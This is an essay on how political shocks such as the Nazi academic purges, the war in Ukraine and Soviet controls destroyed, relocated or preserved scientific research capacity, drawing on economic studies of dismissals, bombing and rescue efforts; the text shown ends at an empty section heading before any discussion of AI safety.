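# How Scientific Capacity Has Been Moved, Saved or Lost Under Political Shocks, and What This Implies for AI Safety

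## What research capacity is and how a political shock can destroy it

Research capacity is the ability to keep producing research. It depends on researchers, the teams they work in, the training of their successors, equipment, data, money, collaborators elsewhere, and legal permission to do the work. A political shock is a government decision, or a war, that removes some of this for reasons other than scientific merit. For example, it is a political shock if a ministry closes an institute because of the staff's religion or because the results are unwelcome, whereas closing it because the results are poor is ordinary science policy.

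Governments have done this repeatedly since 1933, when Nazi Germany began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from its universities, and conditions have worsened in the past decade. The Academic Freedom Index, which rates countries on factors such as freedom to research and university autonomy, recorded a marked decline in 50 of 179 countries and territories over the ten years to December 2025, and an improvement in only nine. Scholars at Risk, a network that finds temporary university posts for threatened academics, publishes a yearly survey of attacks on higher education. Its *Free to Think 2026* (2026) covers 382 attacks. The previous edition covered 328 verified incidents in 49 countries and territories, according to *Academic freedom under threat around the world*, a summary by Canada's association of university teachers (CAUT). These counts are a poor guide to how much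 research was lost, because a bombed campus and a lecturer stopped at the airport may each count as one incident.

### What can move and what cannot

Data are the easiest part to move, because copying them costs little and leaves the original in place. Money crosses borders almost as easily. People can move too, but they need a job, a visa and permission to leave. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine barred men between 18 and 60 from leaving. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) lists this ban among the reasons why few leading Ukrainian scientists had emigrated.

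Research teams are hard to move. A foreign university that wants a professor may have no post for the technician who keeps the instruments running, and some of what a group can do depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and nobody has fully written down. Long-running observations are even harder to move. Fifty years of measurements from one hillside are valuable because they all come from that hillside, and if the measurements stop, the missing years can't be filled in later.

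Losing equipment does more lasting harm when scientists made it themselves. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists' publications fell by 16% on average and showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. Nearly all of the lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had built or bred themselves. Those who lost only equipment that a supplier could replace published less for two years at most. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, cost $4 million by the university's estimate, but one scientist's worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

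Their model of a laboratory shows why money does not repair this. Purchased equipment, K_g, loses value steadily as technology advances:

K_g(t) = K_g(0) · e^(−θt)

where θ is the rate at which it goes out of date. The specialized stock for a research topic j grows only as the scientist spends time on it:

dK_j/dt = i(t) · K_g(t)

where i(t) is the share of working time, between 0 and 1, that goes into building rather than publishing. An insurer can restore K_g in a month. K_j is the sum of years of somebody's attention, and the only way to get it back is to spend the years again. Scientists in older laboratories did recover, mostly by changing topic, which suggests that some of what they lost was already out of date (though they may also have been more senior and better connected). A researcher who flees without such materials is presumably worse off than one whose laboratory burned down,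 who at least still has the post and the colleagues.

This finding is compatible with an earlier result that seems to contradict it, because the two studies measured different things. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. For the same percentage loss, losing scientists reduced output four times as much as losing buildings and equipment, and only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. But Waldinger measured departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler measured individuals. A department can recover by renovating, or by hiring somebody whose work never needed the lost strains. Both studies give reason to worry most about what took a particular person a long time to build, and the most of it is lost in a human-capital shock, when the researchers themselves are lost.

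Legal permission cannot be moved, because a license to run a trial, the right to award degrees or a place on another country's telescope belongs to whoever granted it. Soviet mathematics shows how much permission matters even when a country has first-rate mathematicians, schools and posts. Borjas and Doran recount in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the authorities read letters to and from American colleagues and required special permission to publish abroad. Control also shaped what people studied. In the late 1980s Soviet authors produced 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. A Bell Labs mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics had been politically dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data.

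### Kinds of shock

A dismissal removes the researcher but leaves the laboratory intact. Budget cuts work more slowly and are harder to recognize as political, since governments also cut research for ordinary fiscal reasons. The cuts do harm largely by causing people to leave research. Wartime cuts in Ukraine ended funding for existing projects and led to layoffs, and Ganguli and Waldinger warn that scientists who change occupation after a layoff often never return.

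A ban on an institution can take away only its right to operate, leaving every researcher, book and bank account in place. Exclusion from a joint program, as happened to British researchers with the European Union's Horizon Europe, cuts people off from partners and shared grants while their own laboratories keep running. Sanctions and boycotts also cut researchers off from foreign partners, by making cooperation with their country illegal or disreputable.

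War can do all of this at once. Ukrainian researchers published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021, and the share of their international papers written with Russian coauthors fell by more than 40%. Of the country's 100 leading universities, 22 suffered substantial damage, but their output fell no faster than that of the others. Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that the disruption of people's lives did more harm than the shelling. This conclusion is early, because papers appear long after the work behind them and much of what came out in 2022 rested on experiments from before the invasion. The number of people who left is also uncertain. Of 535 leading scientists, 5.4% had published from a foreign address, while a survey of a different sample in early 2023 put emigration at 18.9%.

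### Hedges, rescues and substitutes

A hedge is an arrangement that is in place before a shock and limits the loss. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a seed bank in Aleppo, Syria, with 150,000 samples from more than 100 countries. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017), the center deposited 116,484 duplicates in the Norwegian Arctic between 2008 and 2014. War then forced the center out of Aleppo. In September 2015 it began withdrawing the duplicates to start again in Lebanon and Morocco. After a second withdrawal in 2017, it had recovered about 78% of the deposit.

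Shipping the seeds was cheap. The Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* gives a total of just over $75,000 for both rounds, excluding the vault itself and the labor of growing fresh seed. Growing the seed is the slow part. ICARDA is supplying breeders again, but the Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission From Syria to Svalbard* projects that reconstruction will continue until at least 2030. The backup saved the seeds but not the working seed bank, which will have taken 15 years or more to replace.

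A rescue is help that people organize after a shock has begun. Within months of the invasion of Ukraine, volunteers running a database called #ScienceForUkraine had collected more than 2,600 offers of places abroad for Ukrainian students and academics, 16% of them from German institutions. A rescue can also support researchers where they are. The Simons Foundation, an American charity, paid salaries to 405 specialists and doctoral candidates so they could continue their research inside Ukraine.

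A substitute is another body in the same country that takes up work a government has stopped doing, so the task survives whether or not the same people do it. In 2017 the Trump administration let a federal advisory panel on climate assessment lapse, and several of its members later continued the work from Columbia University.

Hedges are rarer than rescues because they cost money even in years when nothing happens. *Protecting Science in Times of Crisis* (Buisse, Bubbers and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Science Council, divides the task of safeguarding science into preparing, protecting and rebuilding. It describes the usual response of organized science as "ad hoc, reactive and limited". The paper also covers crises that are not political, such as museum fires and the Fukushima disaster, but this criticism applies to political shocks too. Rescuers who have not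 prepared often do not know which scientists a crisis has hit, what those scientists need or even where they are.

### Home loss and world loss

When researchers leave a country, the home loss differs from the world loss. Home loss is the research lost to the country that the shock hits, and world loss is the research lost to everyone. In an invented example, a country has 100 researchers, each producing one unit of research a year, and the government dismisses 30 of them. Twenty find posts abroad and work at 80% of their former output, and ten stop doing research. Home output falls to 70 units, a loss of 30. The 20 researchers abroad produce 16 units, so world output is 86 units, a loss of 14.

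These figures change a good deal when we consider that the newcomers may take posts local researchers would otherwise have held, and that the home country will eventually fill at least some of its 30 empty posts.

| Invented case | Home output | Net gain abroad | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 dismissed, 20 of them working abroad at 80% | 70 | 16 | 86 |
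| The same, but 10 newcomers displace equally productive locals, who stop | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| As in the second case, but the home country refills all 30 posts with people half as productive | 85 | 16 | 101 |

If all 20 newcomers displaced equally productive locals, world output would be 70, the same as if nobody had found a post abroad. Something close to this may have happened in mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that the Americans whose research overlapped most with theirs became less productive, and that the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the shortfall, but there was no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. The émigrés' own students did better than their peers,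 but students of the Americans who now faced competition lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

How far this applies elsewhere depends mainly on whether the number of posts is fixed. American mathematics had limited faculty positions and limited attention from readers, and a host that creates new positions for newcomers should see less displacement. Counting papers also treats all research as interchangeable, so 86 understates the loss if the ten who stopped were the only people working on some problem.

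In the table's last case, world output ends slightly above where it began because 30 new people have entered research, but the home country's output is still 15 units a year short. If the weak replacements hold their posts for 30 years, the country loses 450 units. Had it left the posts empty for five years and then hired people as good as those it dismissed, it would have lost 150. Real replacements improve or leave, so the three-to-one ratio is only illustrative, but it shows how filling posts quickly can prolong the damage. Weak appointees also train the next generation. Ganguli and Waldinger report that doctoral students had poorer careers in departments that lost good mathematicians to the Nazi dismissals.

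The world can lose research capacity even when no researcher moves or stops working. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger show in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that the First World War and the subsequent boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies cut researchers off from one another's work. Citations to recent foreign research fell after 1914, paper titles from different countries grew less alike, and the production of basic science declined. Ganguli and Waldinger conclude from this that a boycott also harms the scientists who impose it. That harm is worth weighing, but it is hardly a complete case against boycotts, which people usually defend on grounds other than productivity.

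### Judging a case

Whether an effort worked depends on whom or what it saved, how fast it acted, what it cost, and whether the result lasted.

Speed matters because, as Buisse and colleagues note, scientists' knowledge is more likely to be lost the longer they are out of work. Costs include the grant and any jobs that local researchers lose to newcomers. Organizers tend to answer the last question too early. A fellowship program can place every applicant it accepts and still achieve little that lasts after the money ends, so a useful measure is retention, the share of relocated researchers still working in the host country after their first grant ends.

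Rescues of refugee scholars look more successful than they were because people tend to think of those who became famous in the United States, such as Albert Einstein and Hannah Arendt. The main American committee for refugee professors received over 6,000 applications in the Nazi era and supported 335 people, about one in 18. Laurel Leff, a Northeastern University journalism professor who wrote a book about the scholars America turned away, gave these totals to Inside Higher Ed and treats them as only a rough indication. A Northeastern team has identified 80 women scientists and mathematicians among the applicants. The committee supported four of them, according to Smithsonian Magazine, though many of those it refused reached safety by other routes.

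People forgot the failures for ordinary reasons. The scholars who arrived wrote books and trained students, who later wrote about them. Many of those left behind died, and the remaining traces of them are articles in undigitized journals from the 1920s, some letters, and names on deportation lists. Leff adds that Americans were reluctant to tell this story.

This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that came through it. It leaves out the people nobody helped. It also makes the help look more effective, because universities were reluctant to take young scholars without an established reputation. Many of those who got posts had done distinguished work before they left Europe and might have done well anywhere, so their later careers are weak evidence of what the grants achieved.

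## How scholars dismissed by the Nazis were rescued, 1933–1945

### The purge

On April 7, 1933, less than ten weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the German government enacted a law to purge its civil service, which included university professors. The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, required ministries to retire officials "of non-Aryan descent" and allowed them to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty. Officials could not appeal, and those with less than ten years' service received no pension, which was hardest on the young.

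A decree issued four days later classed anyone with a single Jewish parent or grandparent as non-Aryan (Jewish Virtual Library, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*). The purge therefore caught many people who did not think of themselves as Jewish. In *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45*, Grüttner (2022) found that about 80% of the academics who lost their posts lost them on antisemitic grounds, although fewer than a third belonged to the Jewish community.

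The law spared non-Aryans who had been in state service since August 1, 1914, who had fought at the front in the First World War, or who had lost a father or son in it. Officials applied these exemptions strictly. According to *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), service as a doctor in a field hospital did not count, because a veteran had to have come under enemy fire. The exemptions ended after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935, so two physicists of the same age and rank could lose their posts two years apart. By 1939 about a fifth of all German academics had lost their positions. Their colleagues did little to help. Grüttner points out that the vacancies improved the prospects of younger academics, the group that included the most supporters of the regime.

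Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and repeated the dismissals there within months, introducing an Austrian version of the civil service law in May. The University of Vienna's *Expulsion of teachers and students in 1938* reports that the regime removed around 350 teachers, more than 200 of them on racial grounds and 130 on political ones. The regime also expelled 2,230 students as Jews, so the university lost many future researchers along with their teachers. A Jewish veteran in Vienna had weeks to arrange a move before he lost his post, compared with more than two years in Berlin.

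### The rescue bodies

William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, learned of the German dismissals while traveling in Austria in April 1933 and went home to organize help. On May 22, 41 academics and public figures launched the Academic Assistance Council, according to *22 May 1933* (2023) by Cara, the council's present-day successor. The physicist Ernest Rutherford became president, and by August the council had raised nearly £10,000, most of it from British academics.

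*The Wandering Scholars*, a 1934 newspaper article by Rutherford, explained how the council worked. British universities took in displaced scholars as research guests, and the council paid their living costs, at £182 a year for a single person and £250 for a married one. In its first year, 178 scholars found places in Britain, including 67 at the University of London and 31 at Cambridge. The council depended on the goodwill of lecturers who might come to see the guests as competitors, so it would use only money that the universities could not otherwise have had.

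This rule kept the council short of money. Its first-year income of just over £13,000 would have paid for between 52 and 71 full-year grants. Many of the guests must therefore have lived on other money, such as the special fund Manchester raised for its 16. Rutherford warned that the council could not renew the grants for a second year.

In 1936 the founders accepted that the emergency would not end soon and set up a permanent successor, the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. Cara's *Our History* gives the total raised by 1939 as £100,000. One Cara account says about 2,000 people were helped and another says 1,500 to 2,000, so the money came to £50 to £67 each, or roughly a third of one year's grant. Much of the help must therefore have been advice, introductions and places that others paid for. In 1940, when the British government interned many German academics as enemy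 aliens, the society worked to get them released.

Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist, had fled Frankfurt for his in-laws' home in Zurich. With other exiles he set up the Notgemeinschaft Deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland (Emergency Association of German Scholars Abroad), as Refugee History's *Jewish academic solidarity in Turkish exile* describes. In May 1933 a Jewish preacher in Bern sent Schwartz a postcard about Albert Malche, a Swiss professor who was advising the Turkish government on university reform. Schwartz wired Malche, traveled to Istanbul in early July, and secured places for 30 German professors, as *Philipp Schwartz Der vergessene Retter* (2014) recounts.

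According to Citizendium's *Atatürk's university reforms*, the Turkish government closed Istanbul's old university on July 31, 1933, canceling every teaching contract, and opened Istanbul University in the same buildings the next day. By the end of the year, 42 German academics were working there, most of them on five-year contracts at salaries close to what they had earned at home. Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* adds that dozens of Turkish professors lost their jobs almost overnight to make room for the newcomers. The British council, by contrast, had taken great care not to displace local academics.

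The newcomers directed eight of the twelve basic science institutes, but Schwartz reported that autumn that the medical faculty was short of buildings and equipment. Turkey hired assistants and technicians as well as professors, which made it easier to rebuild a working group. We Refugees Archive's *In the shadow of important men* puts the number of women among them at 20 to 30.

The Notgemeinschaft also kept a card file in Zurich of scholars who had lost their posts. By 1937 it covered 1,794 people, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Philipp Schwartz the forgotten saviour*. Rescuers could use it to look up who had been dismissed and what work they could do. The British society took over the association's staff and archives around the time the society was founded in 1936.

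In the United States, Stephen Duggan, a professor of political science, founded the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars in 1933. The committee eventually supported 335 people. The American Academy for Jewish Research's *Partnership with the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars* describes how it struggled to raise money and get refugees through the American bureaucracy. Universities were short of jobs during the Depression, and the committee chose scholars who would not compete with young Americans. According to *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2015), candidates usually had to be between 30 and 60, to have been forced out of a post, and to have held a regular academic position within the previous two years.

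The Rockefeller Foundation, which had financed European science since the 1920s, applied the same conditions and supplied much of the money. Its first program, from 1933, typically paid half of a scholar's salary if a university or institute paid the rest. By the end of 1936 it had spent $532,181 on 151 scholars in eleven countries, or about $3,500 each, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. By comparison, academic committees in all countries raised about $1 million in their first two years or so, according to the agency's *Reveal exiles assisted by Rockefeller*.

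The foundation started a second program in 1940, when Germany overran France. The foundation's officers disagreed about the program's purpose. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes Joseph Willits, the director for social sciences, who proposed to "shop for the best", and the vice-president Thomas Appleget, who feared confusing "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives". Willits's view largely prevailed. Scholars had to be outstanding, in their productive years, in some danger, likely to improve American scholarship, and sure of a teaching post for at least two years. The foundation planned for 100 people and made 89 awards, but only 52 of the recipients reached America and took up posts. Six more spent part of their travel grants but never got out of Europe. The foundation canceled the other 31 grants because the scholar could not leave or declined.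 In 1942 Willits argued for winding the program down because it increasingly resembled relief.

Many of these scholars went to the New School for Social Research in New York, whose director, Alvin Johnson, had created a "University in Exile" for them. By 1940 the New School had 50 displaced scholars on its faculty and had placed others elsewhere. Richard Courant, a mathematician who had fled Göttingen, wrote in 1936 that the Rockefeller president welcomed the New School because it kept refugees out of the ordinary American universities. Siegmund-Schultze shows that the New School also took people whom other institutions found awkward, such as the left-wing statistician Emil Gumbel.

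### From short grants to permanent posts

The organizers knew that short grants could not solve the problem. Rutherford wrote that temporary fellowships made sense only if they led scholars back to self-supporting work. The fellowships gave scholars time to learn the language, publish and meet possible employers, and he thought two years would be enough for most scholars to find a position.

Of the 1,202 university teachers known by spring 1934 to have lost posts in Germany, 389 had found places elsewhere, mostly temporary ones. By the end of 1936 the Rockefeller Foundation counted 1,639 dismissed scholars, Jewish and non-Jewish. Just over half (835) had posts abroad, and about a quarter (432) appeared to have permanent ones.

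The foundation's own grantees did better, and most found permanent posts. But the foundation had picked scholars with strong reputations, and a university already paying half of a scholar's salary had presumably considered keeping them.

Some scholars moved on even after getting a five-year contract. Becker and colleagues found that 51 German academics of Jewish descent worked at Istanbul University at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than at any other foreign university except Cambridge. In January 1945, only 36 were living anywhere in Turkey. Gumbel, who had moved from Heidelberg to Lyon and then to the New School, was out of work again in 1950, a decade after reaching New York.

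### The help of former colleagues

The committees were only part of the rescue. The Rockefeller Foundation helped 28 of 131 mathematicians who came to the United States from Central Europe. Others relied on colleagues who had left before them. Courant, who moved from Göttingen to Cambridge and then to New York University, found the mathematician Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York.

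Becker and colleagues set out to measure how much such contacts mattered. They began with a published list of displaced German scholars, checked it against 76 studies of particular universities and subjects, and identified 1,370 academics with at least one Jewish grandparent who had lost their posts in Germany. They could trace the movements of 1,327. For each one they counted the Jewish colleagues who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and had emigrated by January 1935. The average academic had 11 such ties. They then estimated

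Emigrated_i = β₁ + β₂ · N_i + β₃ · E_i + controls + ε_i

where Emigrated_i is 1 if person i had left Germany by January 1939 and 0 otherwise, N_i is the number of ties to early émigrés, in tens, and E_i is 1 if person i was an early émigré too. The last term, ε_i, covers everything the equation leaves out. The controls include age, rank, languages and, above all, where and in what subject the person had worked. This means that much of the comparison is between people from the same department who were there at slightly different times. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and emigrated early, so mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before he left had one more tie than those who came after.

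People with many contacts abroad might have been likely to leave anyway, because they were more able or more restless. To account for this, the economists used the exemptions in the 1933 law. Whether a colleague lost his post in 1933 or 1935 depended largely on his war record, which had little to do with anybody else's prospects. The number of colleagues dismissed early can therefore serve as an instrument, a source of variation in N_i unrelated to person i's own qualities. Each additional early dismissal led to about 0.62 more early émigrés.

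With this method, ten more ties to early émigrés raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5.0 percentage points, close to the 5.3 points from the simple comparison. The effect was the same size in 1945. It came almost entirely from people who were still in Germany at the start of 1935, fewer than half of whom got out by 1939. The economists also tested 1,000 invented networks in which they assigned people to the wrong subjects, and none produced an effect as large as the real one.

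The method would fail if seeing colleagues dismissed also frightened people into leaving, regardless of any help those colleagues gave. Becker and colleagues reply that everybody already knew about the dismissals from the newspapers. Fear also would not explain why people followed their colleagues to particular countries. People with ten more ties to early émigrés in the United States or Britain were 43 percentage points more likely to go to one of those two countries and 30 points less likely to go anywhere else. These figures are only correlations, because dismissal dates predict who left but not where they went. Two former colleagues also had a 5% chance of working in the same subject and foreign city at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3% for two people who had never been colleagues.

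Ties between colleagues weakened quickly after they parted. Ten more ties to people who were still colleagues in January 1933 raised the chance of emigrating by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points for ties to former colleagues, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Contacts also mattered much more in the humanities and social sciences, where ten more ties raised the chance by 14.8 points, than in the natural sciences and medicine, where they raised it by 3.5. Foreign scientists read German journals and could judge a physicist's work for themselves, but a historian who had published only in German needed someone to vouch for their work.

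These results suggest that each early placement did more than rescue one scholar, because that scholar could then help others. They also mean that escape depended partly on luck, such as whether a colleague had served at the front in the First World War.

### How many escaped

By January 1945, 81% of the academics in this study had emigrated, compared with 51% of all German Jews. The Nazis murdered 6% of the academics or drove them to their deaths. Laurel Leff's research on American universities seems to conflict with these high rates of escape. Thousands of applicants to the Emergency Committee were unsuccessful. Leff also told Inside Higher Ed that between 1933 and 1941 the United States issued only 944 visas to foreign professors outside the national immigration quotas, although the law set no limit on the number of these visas.

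Both accounts can be right, because they count different people and different outcomes.

| Whom the count covers | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,639 scholars dismissed in Germany by the end of 1936 | Any academic post abroad | 51% |
| The same | A permanent post abroad | 26% |
| 1,327 academics of Jewish descent dismissed in Germany | Emigrating by January 1945 | 81% |
| The same | Escaping the Holocaust | 94% |
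| Over 6,000 applications to the Emergency Committee | A grant | Under 6% |

Becker and colleagues studied people who had held academic posts in Germany. More than three-quarters of them lost those posts in 1933 or 1934 and had years to leave before the war. Leff's figures cover people from all over Nazi-dominated Europe, many of whom came under Nazi rule only after 1938. If every American university refused a scholar who then found safety in London or Jerusalem, that case counts as a refusal in Leff's evidence and as an escape in the other study. The 944 visas also leave out professors who entered under the ordinary quotas, whom the immigration service did not count.

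The 94% does not measure how much research was saved. It includes more than 200 people who had died of other causes by 1945, such as the chemist Fritz Haber, who died of heart failure on the way to Palestine. It also includes anyone who survived but never did research again.

### Whom the selection left out

American visa rules made things worse for the scholars who had been dismissed earliest. Applicants for a professor's visa needed an American appointment and had to have taught continuously for the previous two years, which most people dismissed in 1933 could not have done. Consuls also turned away researchers and librarians because they had not been classroom teachers. A research fellowship in Britain might let a scholar keep working but leave a gap in their teaching record that an American consul could hold against them.

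Antisemitism narrowed the choice further. Some universities would not hire Jews at all, and others allowed one per department. *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, a review of Leff's book in The Nation, reports that the president of Dartmouth College asked the Rockefeller Foundation for an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish". That ruled out Marc Bloch, one of the leading historians in France. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that the foundation invited him anyway in October 1940, and that by April 1941 there were American visas for him, his wife and four of their six children. A new French law then stopped his eldest sons from leaving, and Bloch would not go without them. He joined the Resistance, and the Gestapo shot him in June 1944.

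Old age counted against even the most distinguished scholars. When colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was about 75, the officer in charge called helping him a matter of personal charity. The secretary of the American Mathematical Society advised against inviting him, on the grounds that Hadamard had done nothing significant for a decade. The New School brought him to the United States. Siegmund-Schultze contrasts Hadamard with Felix Hausdorff, an elderly German mathematician of comparable fame, who found no refuge and killed himself.

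The evidence on women is mixed. They made up only 4% of the academics in Becker and colleagues' study, or about 50 people, and were ten percentage points more likely than men of the same rank, age and field to have emigrated by 1945. But emigrating did not guarantee an academic job, and the study covers only women who had already obtained a post. Universities had denied the zoologist Leonore Brecher and the physicist Marie Anna Schirmann the qualification needed for tenure because they were women. American institutions then counted their junior rank against them. Women's organizations tried to provide some of the missing support. The International Federation of University Women's *News Sheet* (1933) describes small grants and private hospitality to help dismissed members continue their research.

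There was a case for choosing scholars by excellence because money and visas were scarce, universities would not accept just anybody, and a foundation that wanted to preserve research could save more of it by starting with the best researchers. But reputation was based on past work, so it was a poor way to judge young scholars, who had most of their research ahead of them. In September 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation declined to help Laurent Schwartz, a brilliant French student without a doctorate. He survived in occupied France under a false name and later became famous for his theory of distributions, which generalizes the idea of a function. When the physicist Hans Bethe lost his post in 1933, his reputation, as measured by entries in biographical reference works, was in the lower half of his field. He found a place at Manchester, then moved to Bristol and Cornell, and won the Nobel Prize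 in 1967.

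## What the dismissals did to German and American science

The scientists the Nazi government dismissed were, on average, better than those it kept. Between 1933 and 1940, German and Austrian universities lost about one in seven of their physicists and chemists and almost one in five of their mathematicians, including 11 past or future Nobel Prize winners. Waldinger compared the number of dismissed scientists with their share of the work German and Austrian scientists had published in leading journals before 1933.

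| Subject | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers | Their share of citations to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The citation counts include citations made as late as the 21st century, so they give more weight to work that turned out to matter. A few very famous people, such as Einstein, presumably account for much of the total in physics.

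German science declined after the war while American science rose. The dismissals may have contributed to both changes, but so may Germany's defeat and destruction, and the United States' growing wealth and much higher spending on research. To separate these causes, economists have compared departments and research fields affected by the dismissals with similar ones that were unaffected.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

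Good departments attract good scientists, and good scientists attract money for laboratories. When a department with many able scientists publishes a lot, it is hard to tell how much of its output is due to the scientists, their equipment or whatever attracted both. The ideal test would randomly remove scientists from some departments and laboratories from others. Nobody would run that test, but outside events sometimes come close to it, and economists call these natural experiments.

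The dismissals were close to a natural experiment because they depended on ancestry and politics and affected departments very unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. Its physicists lived through the same dictatorship, war and occupation as its mathematicians, so they are a useful comparison.

Allied bombing damaged universities nearly at random because it was so inaccurate. No bombing directive listed universities as targets. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart that October also hit 25 other cities, some of them several hundred kilometers away. Later raids were more precise, but they aimed at city centers, and no crew could have picked out a chemistry department. Fires started by the bombing burned equipment, manuscripts and professors'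 private libraries. Moving things to safety did not always help, as when the theoretical physicists at Bonn sent equipment to a small town in Thuringia and bombs hit that site too.

Waldinger put together faculty lists for physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities, 105 departments in all, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each of the 5,716 scientists he counted papers in top journals over the five years around each date, and then added up the papers in each department. He rescaled the totals so that every subject had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Figures for bomb damage came mostly from university archives, where departments had described their losses in order to get money for repairs (which gave them some reason to exaggerate). He then estimated

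Output_dt = β₁ + Σ_t β₂t · Dismissed_d · Year_t + Σ_t β₃t · Destroyed_d · Year_t + D_d + T_t + ε_dt

where Output_dt is the output of department d in year t, Dismissed_d is the number of scientists it lost between 1933 and 1940, and Destroyed_d is the percentage of its buildings that bombs destroyed. Year_t is 1 in year t and 0 otherwise, so each kind of loss has a separate effect at each date. D_d takes out permanent differences between departments, T_t takes out changes that affected all of them at once, and ε_dt is whatever remains. The baseline for the dismissals is 1931. The coefficient β₂t for 1980 therefore measures how far a department had fallen behind since 1931 for each scientist it lost, compared with a department that lost nobody. If the damage had healed, it would be close to zero.

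The average department had ten scientists in 1931, so losing 10% of them meant losing one person. That loss reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output was still lower by a similar amount in 1980. Destroying 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations in 1950, but the effect had disappeared by 1961. In 1970 bombed departments slightly outperformed the others, though this is clear in only some versions of the calculation. They may have benefited from rebuilding with more modern laboratories.

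The four-to-one ratio is less certain than the difference in how long the damage lasted. A university could lend its chemists some of the physicists' rooms, so damage to the chemistry building alone understates the harm from bombing. When Waldinger used the average damage to all the science buildings at a university, the estimated effect in 1950 of losing 10% of buildings rose from 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations. When he used a second set of damage figures to correct for errors in the first, it rose to 0.13, and most of that effect remained in 1961. On that estimate, losing people was less than twice as bad as losing buildings in the short run. But in every version of the estimates, bombed departments had recovered by 1970, while departments with dismissals never did.

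Two more facts count against applying the ratio directly to a modern university. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so losing a random 10% of a department would probably do less harm. Laboratories were also cheap. According to damage claims that Waldinger found, severe bombing cost the Chemical Institute at Cologne about $300,000 in 2011 prices and the Institute of Applied Physics a little over $800,000, less than the price of many single instruments today. The bombing also seems to have harmed mathematicians, who need little equipment, about as much as it harmed chemists. This suggests some of the harm came from disruption, although splitting the data by subject leaves small samples.

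The damage to a department depended heavily on which scientists it lost. Losing one in the top 5%, by citations to work from before the dismissals, reduced its long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. The dismissals still had a clear effect when Waldinger excluded these scientists.

The gap lasted until 1980, and controlling for each of several other possible explanations hardly changed the results. These were the division of Germany into occupation zones, the West German states' takeover of the universities, competition from new universities, the stagnation of cities near the Iron Curtain, and the murder and flight of Jewish residents, which changed some cities more than others. Leaving out Austria and East Germany also made little difference. The departments that lost scientists had not been declining before 1933.

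### How many papers Germany lost

Waldinger's estimates imply that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or about a third of what they would otherwise have published. The dismissed scientists wrote 1,181 such papers over the same years. The bombing reduced the output of the departments it hit by 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or 5.7%, so the estimated loss from the dismissals was about nine times as large.

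The larger figure covers more than one generation, which helps explain the gap between 9,576 and 1,181. The average dismissed chemist was in his or her late forties in 1933 and would have retired by the mid-1950s anyway. Most of the missing papers are therefore ones that their successors, and the generations after them, would have written.

The estimate of 9,576 papers exaggerates Germany's loss to the extent that good young scientists moved from damaged departments to undamaged ones. Suppose two German departments publish 100 papers each. One loses its best people and its reputation, so a young chemist who would have written ten papers there takes a job at the other. The first department now publishes 90 papers and the second 110. Comparing them shows a gap of 20 papers, but the country still publishes 200.

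Comparing German departments with each other also introduces an error in the other direction, because it misses harm that fell equally on all of them, such as foreign students no longer coming. Nobody knows which error is larger. The worldwide loss was presumably well below 9,576 papers, since most of the dismissed scientists found university posts abroad, and at least some of the students who would have gone to Göttingen or Berlin could study with them there.

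### Why the damage lasted

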